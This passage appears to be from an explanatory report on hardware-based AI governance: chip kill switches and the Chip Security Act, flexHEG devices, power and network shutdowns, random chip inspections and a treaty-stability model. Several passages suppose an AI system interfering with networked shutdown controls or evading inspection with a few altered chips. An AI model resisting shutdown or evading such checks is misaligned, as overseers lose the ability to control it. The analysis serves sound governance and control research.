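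Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill doesn't involve kill switches, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the text it quotes only prevents anyone from interpreting the act as requiring a kill switch. CSIS also noted that the draft it examined would let the government make measures such as slowing chips down mandatory within two years, after the feasibility study. Critics therefore have some reason to worry about what might follow.

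Petrie and colleagues, who designed FlexHEG, argue that chips that only report on their use would give governments no new coercive power, since anyone could refuse to report and accept the consequences. For chips that enforce rules, their safeguard against coercion is that several states must agree. Ansari doubts that engineering can settle the matter, because countries that import chips will object to anyone having the power to switch the chips off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a common model for AI treaties, cannot remotely shut down a nuclear reactor.

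A voluntary tool can become a condition of doing business. In August 2025, Nvidia contrasted kill switches with optional software under the user's control. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some customers.

Much of this objection disappears if the owner keeps the signing key and uses the control only to restrain an AI system, because no foreign government then gains power over the chips. But the owner must be willing to shut down its own system, perhaps at great expense and while competitors continue.

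### Chips without the control

A new control doesn't affect chips already in use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued during the 18 months to four years that CNAS expects a hardened chip to take, the computing power of uncontrolled chips would grow to about 3.5 to 28 times its starting level before the first controlled chip went on sale.

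If every chip sold from then on had the control, the uncontrolled share of computing power would fall to half after 10 months and to about 6 percent after 40. But the uncontrolled chips would still have as much computing power as before, apart from those that wore out, and better algorithms would let them do more with it. They also wouldn't have to be in one place to train a model. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the learned numbers in a model, on machines on different continents.

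Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records. Owners would return some chips to have flexHEG hardware added, and inspectors would monitor the rest. This may be practical because a fairly small number of large companies own most of the chips. Governments could still pressure companies to falsify their records, and Aarne and Petrie accept that a census would miss some chips. They would probably exempt gaming cards, since anyone who collected enough of them to train a leading model would attract attention. A few gaming cards would still be enough to run or fine-tune a smaller model.

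Foreign production is harder to deal with because a country that makes its own advanced chips can leave out the control. Experts disagree about how soon China could make such chips on a large scale. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas and another that some Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

Controlling where an AI model can run may matter more for restraining it than controlling every chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting the model so that only approved flexHEG devices can decrypt it. Older chips would then matter less because they could not decrypt a copy. The encryption has to be in place before anyone releases the model, and a thief who extracted the decrypted model from a single device would defeat it.

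### Power, networks and inspectors

Authorities can stop any chip, whatever its age or manufacturer, by cutting off its electricity. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to restricting AI work at the data center level or to inspecting data centers regularly. They give controls built into chips their lowest readiness rating.

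At 1,200 watts each, 100,000 accelerators draw 120 megawatts, not counting cooling, and that much demand is hard to hide. A person who can open the circuit breaker by hand and disconnect the backup supply can shut down an AI system, whatever it has learned about its processor. If the only way to operate the breaker is through networked software, the system may be able to interfere with it.

A power cut requires access to the site and also stops every harmless job in the building, which is a reason to hesitate. Disconnecting the network is less drastic. It prevents a system from copying itself elsewhere or contacting people outside, but the system keeps computing. A dead-man switch can then stop the computing. Chips that renew one-day licenses over the network would halt within a day of losing their connection, even if nobody could get into the building.

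Power use can also help inspectors find undeclared data centers. Ansari notes that inspectors would need other evidence to distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study shows how often monitoring power use would raise false alarms.

Random inspection can reveal tampering without a check of every chip:

- chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − share of chips altered)ⁿ, where *n* is the number inspected

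As with Petrie's samples of newly made chips, inspecting 300 gives about a 95 percent chance if 1 percent are altered. The size of the fleet makes almost no difference, but the number of altered chips matters a great deal. In a fleet of 100,000:

| Altered chips | Share of the fleet | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3% |

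Ten separate inspections would raise the chance of detection from 26 percent to about 95 percent, if the altered chips stayed in place. Random inspection therefore works well against a company that wants to unlock thousands of chips, but poorly against an AI system or an accomplice that needs only a few.

The table's figures also depend on inspectors recognizing every altered chip they examine. If they missed half of them, the chance of detection in the first row would fall from 95 to 78 percent. People have defeated seals easily, so inspectors shouldn't rely on a seal alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest adding tamper-resistant cameras and logs of when each device was switched off, and requiring owners to explain the gaps.

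Inspectors also need a register of chips so that they know which ones to expect. An owner might claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret site. If the chips needed licenses, the authorizer could refuse to license the missing ones, and other governments would worry less about whether the claim was true.

Nvidia already combines inspections with penalties. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that the company sent field inspectors and called customers to check that their businesses were genuine, then removed many from its list of approved buyers. This can work without special hardware, but a company that inspects its own customers loses sales when it finds a problem.

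Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for a more independent system. According to Ansari, the IAEA keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them through site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Inspectors can also count chips, but a finished computation leaves no equivalent of radioactive traces. They would have to rely more on records, so chips that can produce trustworthy records would still help them.

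Aarne and Petrie also expect intelligence agencies to search for secret data centers, as they have searched for undeclared nuclear sites. One of their examples is the suspected Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, before international inspectors had seen the site. Discovering a violation may therefore lead to an attack rather than an orderly investigation.

Other states' responses matter because a treaty lasts only while its members prefer it to an open race. Aarne and Petrie model this choice for two rivals. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Neither side gains by cheating as long as:

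- value of winning the race × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after cheating first < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 percent. The result depends heavily on how much leaders value victory, which nobody can measure.

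The model also leads Aarne and Petrie to doubt that chips should enforce a treaty's rules. If chips only report, a state can abandon the limits as soon as it detects a violation by its rival. But if chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly escaped them could build up a lead while its rival's chips were still restricted. They therefore think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable.
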